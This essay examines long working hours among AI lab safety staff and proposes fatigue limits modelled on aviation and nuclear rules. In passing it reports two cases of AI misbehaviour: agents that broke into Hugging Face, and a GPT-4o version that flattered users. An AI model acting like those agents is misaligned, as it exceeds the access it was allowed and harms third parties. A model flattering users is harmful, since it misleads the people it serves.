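Greg Yang, another co-founder of xAI, became an informal adviser in January 2026 after being diagnosed with Lyme disease. Yang said intense work had brought on the symptoms, according to DoNews. Fidji Simo, a senior executive at OpenAI, took medical leave and then gave up her full-time post for a part-time advisory role. She has a chronic condition that can cause palpitations, dizziness and fainting.

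A job can exclude people without making them ill. Lyme disease comes from a tick bite, and nothing in the ifeng report suggests that work caused Simo's condition. But someone who needs 12 hours of sleep on a bad day, as Yang sometimes did, might manage a demanding job with normal hours but not the same job in a hardcore culture.

None of the three was mainly a safety evaluator. They were also prominent enough for their health to make the news and wealthy enough to stop working. A junior evaluator with similar health problems would probably leave without public explanation, or stay while their health got worse.

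### Retention at other labs

The best-known comparison between labs comes from the investment firm SignalFire, which used public career data. In 2025 it estimated the share of recruits who were still at each company after two years. If people left at a constant rate over that time, the estimates imply the following annual attrition:

| Lab | Still there after two years | Implied annual attrition |
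|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

At these rates, a team of 20 would lose between about 1.1 and 2 person-years of work a year while replacements learn, so the 50% case above is far worse than the average at these companies. But the figures cover all kinds of staff, and a safety team's retention could be much better or worse than that of the rest of its company. The figures also predate most of the departures described here, so they are a poor guide to retention in late 2026.

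The ranking gives little support to the idea that long hours alone drive people away. Anthropic's staff have described development pushes of more than 90 hours a week, yet the company had the best retention of the four. Perhaps people tolerate such hours when they believe in the work, or perhaps few of its staff work them. Retention would also be high at a company where people stayed only for the value of their shares.

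### Other reasons people leave

Much of the turnover at AI labs has explanations other than overwork, and some people were laid off or fired. The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok had left since SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, but that figure includes layoffs and firings as well as resignations. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that the company laid off about 60 people who worked on its image and video tool in November. Musk said some of the February exits were part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*.

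Some of the other exits were about money. The merger gave xAI's shareholders stock in a much more valuable company, so staff who wanted to start their own businesses could better afford to. One of them, Vahid Kazemi, wrote that all AI labs were building the same thing and that it was boring. Axios lists other reasons people move between labs, including to get more computing power, to influence what a company builds, and to secure a large pay package before AI can do more of the research. Some people resign because AI itself alarms them.

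People's public explanations don't help much to distinguish these motives. eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* notes that none of the six founders who had left by then expressed any hostility. They may have been sincere, but people who still own shares in a company, or may want to work with its owner again, have good reasons to be polite. Exit interviews by someone outside the company would be more informative, particularly if the lab could compare the answers with the hours each person worked.

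Departures can also help safety elsewhere. Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on AI risks. An evaluator who moves to a rival lab still knows which tests work and which mistakes to avoid, even if confidentiality rules protect the details. But someone who leaves a safety team of three for a team of 60 shrinks the first by a third and enlarges the second by less than 2%. The field may know as much as before while the lab with the weakest checks gets weaker.

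## Whether a sense of mission justifies the hours

Many people at AI labs work long hours because they think the work is exceptionally important, and some think it could decide whether humanity survives. The case for such hours in safety work has four premises:

1. Little time is left to make AI safe.
2. Few people can do the work, and training more takes years.
3. Those people get more of it done when they work longer hours.
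4. They choose the hours freely.

If all four are true, a lab that sends its safety researchers home at six is overruling them and wasting some of the most valuable hours anyone can work. Doctors who work through an epidemic reason in much the same way, and most people admire them for it.

Some well-informed people believe that time is short. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that this is a personal estimate and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower. Still, anyone who shares Hubinger's view has a strong reason to work weekends.

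### The case in its supporters' words

Toby Pohlen concluded from the 36-hour push to launch the first Grok that companies should "grind with purpose". *xAI founding member describes 'grind' to get first Grok model out* quotes his argument that a small, skilled team can beat much bigger companies when the goal and the means of reaching it are "crystal clear". He also told readers not to "confuse pain with progress" or work late to be seen.

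In a February 2025 memo to Google's Gemini staff, Sergey Brin wrote that in his experience "about 60 hours a week is the sweet spot of productivity". The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* prints the whole memo, in which Brin also says that people who work a lot more than that can burn out or lose creativity. The memo is therefore an argument against weeks of 80 to 100 hours, as well as the demand for long hours that people usually cite it as. It did not change Google's official policy of at least three days a week in the office, according to *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week* (Ma, 2025).

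Researchers who told the Wall Street Journal that they choose to work long hours talked about time and curiosity. Josh Batson of Anthropic said they were trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". PYMNTS reports that Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind said nobody wants to leave good ideas unexplored in a competition against time. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI safety researcher Dan H wrote that many researchers "find great returns working 80+ hours a week".

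These are sincere reports from people who have done the work, but none is a measurement. Brin and Pohlen were also talking about a different mission. Brin's memo is about winning "the final race to AGI" (AI about as capable as people at most tasks), and in it he complains that Google's products are overrun with filters. An urgent need to build AI first can lead to the same 60-hour week as an urgent need to make it safe, but the argument above applies only to making it safe.

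### What the extra hours produce

The best-known evidence on long weeks comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel (2014) reanalysed records that investigators had collected for a government committee, mostly in 1916. The factories paid most workers by the piece, so they kept careful counts of output. His main data are 122 weekly observations on four groups of workers, with weeks ranging from 24 to 72.5 hours.

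Below 49 hours a week, output was proportional to hours. Above that, each extra hour added less, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced roughly as much in 56 hours as in 70. Working on Sunday reduced the week's output by about 10%, even when total hours stayed the same. Pencavel estimated that six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days.

According to soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, a later version of the study found that in weeks of 49 hours or more, 1% more hours went with only about 0.17% more output, which was not clearly different from zero. At that rate, going from 50 to 60 hours would raise output by about 3%.

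Someone who finishes 100 units of work in 50 hours would then finish 103 in 60. Their average falls from 2 units an hour to 1.7, which they might hardly notice, but each of the ten extra hours yields about 0.3. This may be why long weeks feel more productive than they are. The low yield also weakens the argument that scarce talent justifies long hours, because ten people who each add ten hours would contribute about 30% as much as one more trained colleague working 50 hours.

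On this curve, 60 hours isn't the best number to work either, because it is close to the point where an extra hour adds nothing. Most of the hours between 50 and 60 already added little output for the time spent.

The munitions workers also had a mission, since they were making shells for a war that was killing men their own age. Pencavel suggests that people may suppress fatigue in a national emergency. If these workers did, their sense of emergency still did not remove the limit on how long they could work productively.

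There are good reasons to doubt that the curve fits AI research. Pencavel concedes that his data may look almost anecdotal, and few of his weeks were longer than 63 hours, so the position of the peak is uncertain. In a second set of records, on 43 women who mostly worked under 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. The munitions work was also repetitive and often heavy, whereas a researcher can switch to an easier task in the evening or solve a problem on the walk home, and one good idea in the 58th hour of a week could be worth more than the rest of the month's work. On the other hand, workers who fell ill dropped out of the munitions records, so Pencavel's results may understate the damage from long hours.

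Evidence on office work is limited. In a call-centre study by Marion Collewet and Jan Sauermann, 1% more hours in a day went with about 0.9% more calls, with no threshold at which this relationship changed. But most of the agents worked part-time, so the study can't show what happens in the 70th hour of a week.

Erin Reid's 2015 study of an American consulting firm is closer to the situation at a lab. She interviewed more than 100 people and found that some men had quietly cut their hours while letting colleagues believe they were always working. Their performance reviews were about as good as those of men who did work all the time. The extra hours apparently added little that managers could see, though reviews are a crude measure of what a consultant achieved.

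Nathan Lambert, who was helping to lead the training of the open Olmo models, writes in Interconnects' *Burning out* that overwork pushes him towards narrower, less creative approaches and makes him worse at spotting technical dead ends. If that is common, one month wasted on a dead end could outweigh the gains from a year of late evenings. But Lambert also thinks that catching up with the best models takes long, focused work that is "hard to cheat in time".

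A researcher probably gets more done in 50 hours a week than in 40, but probably not much more in 80 than in 60 when the schedule lasts for months. Nobody has published measurements from an AI lab that would show whether this is true.

### How freely people choose

A person with a calling may accept conditions that others would refuse. Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, interviewed American zookeepers and tested their conclusions with a survey of keepers at 157 zoos. They found that keepers with a calling found more meaning in the work, but were also more likely to see it as a moral duty and to sacrifice pay, comfort and personal time for it.

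Zookeepers with a stronger sense of calling also tended to earn less. In BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, Jeff Thompson suggests that managers may pay such people less because they know these workers won't quit. Low pay could also be the cause, if only the most devoted people take the worst-paid jobs. Top AI researchers are extremely well paid, so an employer that relies on their sense of calling would get extra hours from them rather than lower wages.

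Psychologists distinguish two kinds of passion for an activity, following a 2003 paper by Robert Vallerand and colleagues. People with a harmonious passion love the activity and can put it down, while those with an obsessive passion feel compelled to continue, often because their self-worth or acceptance by others depends on it. One of the paper's studies followed cyclists in Quebec into the winter, when the roads were icy and dangerous. Those still riding had scored higher on obsessive passion than those who stopped, but no higher on harmonious passion. In a later study of nurses, Vallerand's team linked obsessive passion to burnout and harmonious passion to satisfaction at work. These links are correlations, and the scores are self-reported.

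Two researchers who each work 75 hours a week could therefore be in very different positions. Whether they could take two weeks off without feeling ashamed would be more informative than their hours. A hardcore culture makes it harder to take time off without shame because it ties belonging to hours, which is one of the conditions that Vallerand associates with obsessive passion. Brin applied some of the same pressure in his memo when he called people who do the bare minimum "highly demoralizing to everyone else".

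Pressure can also come from the field as a whole. Lambert thinks the best researchers keep going because they feel they will fall behind if they stop. One of his readers who was working through a Saturday commented that nobody was forcing them to, but that people who aren't "all in" don't get to join interesting projects. Organisations may leave individuals to set their own limits. *Advice to a new EA org employee* warns someone joining a fast-moving existential risk group that the group "is not trying to guard you against burnout".

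None of this proves the choice isn't free. Adults choose demanding careers in music and sport under similar pressure, and it would be condescending to tell Batson that he doesn't know his own mind. But freedom of choice is a weaker justification for the hours than it appears, because someone who consents to risking their own health and marriage can't also consent on behalf of the people who will use a model they approved while exhausted. Similarly, a surgeon's enthusiasm doesn't settle whether a patient should accept a surgeon who has been up all night.

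### Commitment and the willingness to stop a launch

People who have sacrificed a lot for a project often find it hard to conclude that it should stop. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked business students to divide research money between parts of an imaginary company. Students who had personally chosen a division that then did badly gave it more money than students who had inherited the choice from someone else. Staw did not study launches, but a team that has given up two months of weekends for a launch date has invested much more than his students did.

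In *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026), Elias Schmied makes a related argument about people who try to do good. They are often unsure whether their work helps or harms, so they need to keep checking. But trying very hard makes them more prone to motivated reasoning, in which people favour the conclusion they want, and leaves them less slack to think about whether their work helps. His point applies especially to AI safety, where a new safety technique may also make models more capable.

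Commitment can also make people harder to overrule. Thompson says that employees with a calling judge their organisation in moral terms and can become "a thorn in management's side", because they feel outrage where others would feel disappointment. This trait is useful in an evaluator whose manager wants to launch soon.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the person is committed to. The zookeepers were more devoted to the animals than to the zoo. In *Do you have what it takes to find a professional calling?* (2011), a blog post about the interviews, Thompson recalls asking keepers what would make them leave, and most said nothing would. When he asked about mistreatment of the animals, a typical keeper answered that it would make them stay and work harder to fix the problem. An evaluator devoted to protecting the public might likewise refuse to sign off on a dangerous model,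 while a colleague devoted to beating a rival lab would look for a reason to approve it.

The keepers' answer is admirable, but management can ignore people who will never leave. An evaluator who responds to every bad decision by working harder may make a careless launch schedule possible, because the tests always get done in time.

### Research, review and release

The argument for long hours is much stronger for some tasks than others. In exploratory research, one success can make up for many failures. Suppose a researcher tries 20 ideas in a year, each with a 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 64%. If longer hours allow 30 ideas but tiredness cuts each idea's chance to 4%, the overall chance still rises to 71%.

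In review, by contrast, one lapse can undo a long run of good decisions. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer reads 30 changes that each contain a serious fault, and has a 1% chance of missing each fault. The chance of catching all 30 is 74%. If tiredness doubles the miss rate to 2%, that chance falls to 55%. The same applies to monitoring live systems and deciding whether to release a model.

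Immersion may also help research because holding a complicated problem in mind takes effort, and a person who stops at five may need an hour the next morning to get back to the same point. A wrong idea usually does little harm, since the next experiment or a sceptical colleague can expose it. But a mistaken finding that a model is safe can go straight into a release decision, so findings used that way need the same care as any other check.

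One person often does both research and checks on the same day. Lambert's list of what fills the extra hours includes one more experiment, one more "vibe test" and one more review of a colleague's code. People may be doing research when they are freshest and leaving checks until they are tired. A lab could avoid some of this with very little effort by having people review risky changes in the morning and letting them explore ideas at night.

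### Short emergencies and the recovery they need

Long hours are sometimes clearly right. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, sets out two conditions for this. The first is that the emergency is short. Skipping sleep may make sense for someone who has five hours to deal with a problem, but over a year they will probably do better by sleeping normally. The second is that people know what to do. When they don't, they need the general abilities that overwork wears down, such as noticing something unexpected.

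Pohlen, who admires hardcore work, says that it is worthwhile when the means are crystal clear. The OpenAI staff who worked late on a Sunday to make GPT-4o less flattering had good reason to, because they knew what to change and users were at risk until they changed it. The means of keeping highly capable AI safe are not clear. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

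It also isn't obvious that the first condition holds. In 2022, Salamon would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years or after more than thirty. Anyone who began treating the situation as an emergency that summer has now been doing so for over four years. Lambert calls AI progress a "long-haul". A product launch is different because the company chose the date and can usually move it.

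After a real emergency, people need time to recover before they do anything that depends on sustained attention. The study of Microsoft users found that even two short nights can slow people down for days, so a single lie-in is unlikely to be enough after 36 hours awake. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) went back to the munitions records to test the hypothesis that a long week leaves too little time to recover and so lowers performance in later weeks. For a lab, recovery would mean several free days, somebody else on call, and a later date for whatever was due next. If the next deadline doesn't move, the recovery week is likely to become the start of another crunch.

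People who expect a crisis have an extra reason to pace themselves. Some important safety tests may become possible only once a lab has trained a dangerous model. A safety team will be more useful at that point if it hasn't spent the previous two years exhausted.

### Researchers who question the race

Some critics think the labs are in too much of a hurry, whatever hours their staff work. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web, his complaint was that their safety work is inadequate for the pressure it is done under, not that it is fake. In its account, he also objected that researchers who see the danger continue because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling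 with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

Coxon believed the first premise at least as strongly as any supporter of long hours, but his conviction led him to leave. He wrote that executives and senior researchers privately say they fear AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his shares would have begun to vest, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value.

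Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed, as most of the zookeepers said they would. Staying or leaving could be reasonable, depending on whether one more careful person inside a lab changes what the lab does.

Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist published his own warning, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. But he also saw a strong reason to keep training better models quickly, since defenders will need them against other AI systems.

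Neither man's argument was about overwork. The same is true of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic early in 2026 and wrote of a "whole series of interconnected crises", according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Their statements are therefore not evidence that long hours make AI less safe, but they do challenge the assumption that getting more done sooner serves the mission.

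### If a lab that rests alone falls behind

Supporters of intense work can reply that one lab's restraint achieves nothing, because a less careful rival takes the lead. The investor Harry Stebbings made a commercial version of this argument in 2025, when he told European founders that working seven days a week was "the required velocity to win". Nolan reports that Ivee Miller, a partner at another investment firm, answered that burnout is one of the top three reasons young companies fail.

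How far a lab would fall behind by cutting hours depends on how much work gets done in the extra hours. If it cut the work week from 60 hours to 50 and the munitions curve applied, it would lose about 3% of its output, or 11 days of progress a year. If output were proportional to hours, it would lose a sixth, or two months. A two-month delay could matter in a close race, though an 11-day delay probably would not.

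If the larger figure is right, overtime by the people who build models also brings dangerous models closer. If everyone at every lab gets 10% more done each week, safety researchers do 10% more a week but have about 9% fewer weeks, so the total amount of safety work done before those models arrive stays the same. This calculation assumes that progress depends on staff effort. Pachocki attributes it mainly to computing power, in which case the builders' overtime does less harm but also gains the lab less. Either way, the mission argument supports long hours for safety researchers better than for the people building models and products, who are most often reported to work them.

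The reply also depends on the world being safer with this particular lab in front. Staff at several labs believe this about their own employer, and they can't all be right.

If labs really can't slow down alone, that supports limits that apply to all of them. Two labs that both cut their hours keep their relative positions. China's 2021 ruling against the 996 schedule covered every employer in the country, though a ruling has little effect if companies ignore it. Pachocki wants common safety standards that labs must meet before they continue, enforced by outside auditors or governments. A national rule would not satisfy those who worry about foreign competition. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America can't pause because China won't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

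A lab has some room to limit hours even if its competitors don't. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI still released its most capable public model in early September. Limiting the hours of people who check models is a much smaller step than a pause. If one employee in twenty reviews risky changes, watches live systems or decides on releases, cutting their week from 60 hours to 50 removes less than 1% of the lab's total working hours. The lab would lose more time if launches had to wait for those few people, but in that case it has too few of them and should hire more.

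## Fatigue rules in aviation and nuclear power, and how a lab could use them

American airlines and nuclear plants must limit the hours of people whose mistakes could kill others. Several parts of their rules would suit the small group of staff at an AI lab who test, approve and monitor releases. The rules would not fit a lab unchanged, because researchers have no shifts and often work at home.

### The Colgan Air crash

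On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 stalled and crashed on its approach to Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The captain's control column had shaken to warn him that the plane was about to stall. He should have pushed the column forward to gain speed, but he pulled it back.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed both pilots' sleep in its *Aircraft Accident Report*. The pilots were based in Newark, but the captain lived near Tampa and the first officer near Seattle. The first officer had travelled across the country overnight on two cargo planes, and reportedly slept for three and a half hours on board and another five and a half in the airline's crew room. The captain spent the night in the crew room. He logged into a company computer at 3:10 a.m. and again at 7:26, so he had probably been awake for about 15 hours when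 the plane crashed.

The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but could not determine how much it contributed to their errors. Rested pilots make the same mistakes, and another Colgan crew missed similar warning signs a month later. The captain had also struggled in flight tests throughout his career. FlightGlobal reported that Board chair Deborah Hersman wanted to add fatigue to the official contributing factors, but her colleagues voted against it.

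The crash led to stricter limits on pilots' hours anyway. The NTSB had been pressing for action on fatigue since 1990, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was already working on new rules when Congress ordered it to finish them in 2010. The FAA published the rules in January 2012, and airlines had to comply from January 2014.

The new limits on duty hours would probably not have stopped the flight. The captain was due to report at 1:30 p.m., after more than 21 hours off. The current rules would let him work for up to 12 hours from then, and the crash came less than nine hours in. He had enough time to rest but spent it in a poor place to sleep. Lab staff who sleep at the office during a sprint could have the same problem, since a ten-hour break on a sofa may not provide much rest.

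### The limits for pilots

The rules are in Part 117 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR Part 117). They limit the flight duty period, which runs from when a pilot has to report for work until the plane parks after the last flight. The limit depends on the starting time and the number of flights. These are the hours that eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*, in the government's online edition of the regulations, allows for a crew without spare pilots:

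| Scheduled start | One flight | Seven or more flights |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 3:59 a.m. | 9 | 9 |
| 5:00 to 5:59 a.m. | 12 | 10.5 |
| 7:00 to 11:59 a.m. | 14 | 11.5 |
| 1:00 to 4:59 p.m. | 12 | 10.5 |
| 5:00 to 9:59 p.m. | 12 | 9 |
| 11:00 to 11:59 p.m. | 10 | 9 |

A pilot who starts at 8 a.m. can work five hours longer than one who starts at 2 a.m. Start times are in the time zone the pilot's body has adjusted to, and the limit is half an hour shorter for a pilot who has not adjusted to local time.

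Pilots must also have at least ten hours of rest before a duty period, including the chance to get eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. If a pilot finds that the break won't allow this, *14 CFR 117.25* (2012) requires them to tell the airline and not report for duty until they have had the required rest. They must also get at least 30 hours free in any seven days. eCFR's *Cumulative limitations* (2012) caps duty at 60 hours in any seven days and 190 in any 28, and flying time at 100 hours in 28 days and 1,000 in a year. The weekly cap applies to any 168 consecutive hours, so an airline can't avoid it by splitting a heavy stretch of work across two calendar weeks.

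The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2022) lets the captain and the airline together extend a duty period by up to two hours if something unforeseen happens before take-off. If the extension takes the duty more than 30 minutes over the limit, the airline must report it to the FAA within ten days. The airline must also correct any cause within its control. Each pilot must confirm before a flight that they are fit for duty. A pilot who reports being too tired may not fly, and the airline may not let them.

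Cargo airlines are exempt, although they can choose to follow the rules. The FAA left them out because it estimated that the cost would exceed the benefit, partly because cargo planes carry so few people. In August 2013, a UPS cargo plane crashed short of the runway in Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. The NTSB listed the first officer's fatigue as a contributing factor and attributed it to how she had used her time off.

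### How a fatigue risk management system works

A fixed limit treats all ten-hour duties with the same start time alike, however well the pilots sleep beforehand. A fatigue risk management system (FRMS) uses data on sleep and performance to find which duties leave people tired. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, publishes guidance on running one, a process with roughly five steps.

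1. **Predict.** Planners run a draft roster through a mathematical model, typically a descendant of the two-process model of sleep. The model estimates when crews will sleep and how alert they will be at each point, such as a landing at 5 a.m. ICAO's guidance warns against relying on such models alone, because they predict an average person's fatigue and can't show whether a particular pilot is fit to fly.
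2. **Measure.** Volunteers wear wrist monitors that estimate sleep from movement, and they keep sleep diaries. They also rate their own tiredness at set points in a flight and may take a reaction-time test lasting a few minutes. The airline can then check whether the model was right about that route.
3. **Report.** Pilots report fatigue when it happens, including duties they had to refuse. The airline promises not to punish honest reports, though it can still act against deliberate or reckless behaviour.
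4. **Act on thresholds.** The airline decides in advance what will trigger a change. For instance, it might review a route if more than 5% of crews slept under five hours before it, and then move the departure or add a pilot. (These numbers are invented.) Deciding beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result when the roster is already full.
5. **Audit.** A group that includes managers, schedulers and pilots checks whether the changes worked. The regulator reviews the system too.

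A US airline needs an approved fatigue risk management system to exceed any limit in Part 117. eCFR's *Fatigue risk management system* lists six required parts, including a reporting system and a way to monitor fatigue. The airline must also show that the arrangement is at least as safe as the limit it replaces. This puts the burden of proof on the company that wants longer hours, whereas a lab evaluator worried about fatigue currently has to persuade managers that the hours are unsafe.

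### Whether the rules reduce fatigue and accidents

Long duty periods seem to be more dangerous. In a 2003 study, Jeffrey Goode compared American airline accidents involving human error with the hours pilots normally worked. Duty periods of 13 hours or more accounted for about 1% of pilots' duty time but 5% of the accidents. Accidents are so rare that this 5% was only a few accidents, and long duty periods may have differed in other ways, such as how often they ended at night.

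Accident records can't show whether Part 117 has helped. After the Colgan crash, American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without another major fatal crash, but the first five of those years came before the new limits took effect. Congress also greatly increased the flying experience required of new first officers. Christopher Hart (2017), then a member of the NTSB, noted that fatigue was a cause, contributing factor or finding in 20% of the Board's major investigations.

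Studies of tiredness are more informative because tired pilots are far more common than crashes. A 2019 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency found that pilots were often very tired at the end of night flights, even when the duty had lasted ten hours or less. A cap on duty length therefore does little to help someone who has to concentrate at 4 a.m. Evidence on fatigue risk management systems (FRMS) is more limited. A 2022 review by Madeline Sprajcer and colleagues found few evaluations of complete systems, although individual parts had better support.

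Under-reporting is probably the biggest weakness. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, collected surveys of more than 6,000 pilots between 2010 and 2012. In the British survey, 43% said they had involuntarily fallen asleep in the cockpit. The association found that 70% to 80% of tired pilots would not report fatigue or declare themselves unfit to fly. A union has an interest in showing that rosters are too harsh, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer. But even if the true rate of non-reporting is half as high, an airline that receives few reports can't conclude that its crews are rested.

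This problem is likely to be worse in a hardcore culture, where admitting to tiredness may look like a lack of commitment. A rule that depends only on people declaring themselves unfit would probably fail there. Hour limits have the advantage of applying even when nobody admits to being tired.

### Maintenance staff, guards and rocket crews

An evaluator's job is in some ways closer to that of the mechanic who inspects the plane than to the pilot's. Aviation rules protect mechanics from fatigue much less than they protect pilots. The American rule for mechanics, *Maintenance and preventive maintenance personnel duty time limitations*, requires 24 consecutive hours off in any seven days, or the equivalent over a month.

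Nuclear fatigue rules cover a wider range of jobs. In 1999 the Union of Concerned Scientists reported that workers at one Midwestern plant had logged more than 50,000 hours of overtime in a year. Later that year plant worker Barry Quigley petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to limit hours, and the NRC adopted limits in 2008, as the group recounts in *Managing Nuclear Worker Fatigue*. The limits, in Subpart I of 10 CFR Part 26, apply to people who operate or maintain equipment that matters to public safety, and to armed guards and some emergency staff, according to eCFR's *FFD program applicability to categories of individuals*. Most other employees have no such limits.

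eCFR's *Work hours* allows covered staff to work at most 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. They normally need a ten-hour break between shifts and a 34-hour break in any nine days. Plants must also either give a minimum number of days off or keep each person's average to 54 hours a week over up to six weeks. The NRC added the second option in 2011, after the industry's trade group argued that the rules on days off impeded good safety practices and worsened workers' lives, as the Federal Register (2011) records.

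Nuclear plants have crunch periods too. During an outage, when a reactor shuts down for refuelling or repairs, the operator can't sell electricity from it and wants to finish quickly. For the first 60 days, the limits on average hours and normal days off don't apply to most covered staff working on the outage, and maintenance workers need only one day off in seven. A weekly cap of 72 hours still applies. It rules out 80-hour weeks but lets maintenance workers work a 996 schedule, which is exactly 72 hours and wouldn't be legal for them in normal operation.

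A plant needs a waiver before anyone can exceed the limits. eCFR's *Waivers and exceptions* requires a manager to decide that the extra work is necessary to prevent or reduce a danger, or to keep the site secure. A supervisor must then assess the worker face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work starts, and consider at least the past 14 days of work. The plant must record its reasons. In one worked example, the NRC advises sending a guard home once a replacement has arrived, because no danger justifies a waiver any longer. Plants report their waivers every year and review whether they have enough staff.

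Exceptions can still accumulate. The NRC allowed the Palisades plant in Michigan to use the looser outage limits for up to 60 days from January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK*. In June the NRC proposed a further exception for events, such as severe weather, that force staff to stay on site. The law firm Pillsbury says plants could then use other fatigue controls for up to 60 days.

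Rocket launches may be the closest match to a model launch. For experimental flights, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rest rules for vehicle safety operations personnel* (2013) limits safety staff to 12 hours at a stretch and 60 hours in the seven days before a launch. Companies with a full launch licence write their own rules, which under *Work shift and rest requirements* (2020) must cover shift length, rest before the countdown and who can approve an exception. SpaceX, which owns xAI, therefore already has to plan rest for its launch safety staff.

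### A launch week under similar rules

Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees and 100 of them do work that its scheme covers: four people who approve releases, 24 on call for live systems, 40 evaluators and red-teamers, and 32 reviewers of high-risk changes. High-risk changes are those to system prompts, reward code, access rules and the software that runs safety tests. The other 1,900 employees keep their usual hours, but those who deploy a high-risk change have to follow the sign-off rule too. The lab could adopt these rules:

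| Rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| At most 60 hours in any seven days, with ten hours off between working days | Pilots |
| No sign-off by anyone who has been awake longer than they slept in the past 48 hours, or longer than 16 hours | Sleep research |
| Two approvers for high-risk changes between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. | Added for the lab |
| No launch until evaluators have had the final model for ten working days | Added for the lab |
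| Written waivers, only to reduce a danger to users or the public | Nuclear plants |
| Hours and sleep over the previous 72 hours in every serious incident report | Accident investigators |

The sign-off rule adapts one that Drew Dawson and Kirsty McCulloch proposed in 2005. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night can give sign-off until 16 hours after waking, and someone who sleeps six hours can do so until 12 hours after waking. The cut-offs are conventions, because no experiment has found an hour at which judgement suddenly fails. After the short nights of the Codex sprint, French-Owen would have reached the limit between 4:30 and 6:30 p.m., before his team finished deploying at 4 a.m. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to find a rested colleague to finish the job or delay the announcement.

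Suppose testing should start on Monday the 1st for a launch on Monday the 15th, but the final model arrives on Thursday the 4th. With a fixed launch date, the evaluators would have seven working days instead of ten. Under the scheme, the launch moves to Thursday the 18th, and nobody has to risk looking uncommitted by asking for the extra three days. If developers change the model during testing, the evaluators decide which tests to repeat, and the launch moves again if those tests don't fit.

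On the night before the launch, an engineer in San Francisco finds a fault in the system prompt and submits a correction at 11:30 p.m. The night-shift reviewer, who got up at 2 p.m. after a full day's sleep, can approve it. The change also needs a second approver, because the body clock can impair even someone who has not been awake for long. A colleague in London, who has not spent the evening with the launch team, checks it at 7:30 a.m. local time, the start of a normal working day.

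The rules should favour caution. Anyone on call can act alone to pause an evaluation or withdraw an update, at any hour and however long they have been awake, but restoring the update at night takes two people. If withdrawing an update requires hours of difficult work, a manager can waive the weekly limit, but only after speaking to the person and considering their past two weeks. A planned announcement would never justify a waiver.

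If the new prompt causes harm, the incident report would include how long each approver had been awake, how much they had slept and how many other changes they had reviewed that day. For comparison, the lab should collect the same figures for a random sample of launches that went well.

### What the scheme would cost

If the 100 covered staff would otherwise work 75 hours in launch week, the cap removes 1,500 of their 7,500 hours. The lab could replace those hours with 25 more trained people on 60-hour weeks (1.25% of its workforce) or about 38 on 40-hour weeks (1.9%). It could instead let the work take 25% longer, extending a two-week sprint by half a week. With four launches a year, the delay would total about two weeks.

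These are upper estimates, because they assume the 75th hour is as productive as the first. If the munitions records apply here, most hours above 60 add little output. But new evaluators take months to become useful, so a lab that starts the scheme today would have to accept later launches until they are ready.

Night cover is cheap by comparison. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, and about five allowing for leave and sickness. Adding a second approver from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. takes another 56 hours a week, or 1.4 people. A California lab with enough qualified staff in London may not need to hire anyone for that shift, because it normally runs from 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. London time.

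The minimum test period delays the release only if the model arrives late for testing. Each day late then pushes the release back a day, which at least gives the developers a reason to deliver the model promptly.

### Objections

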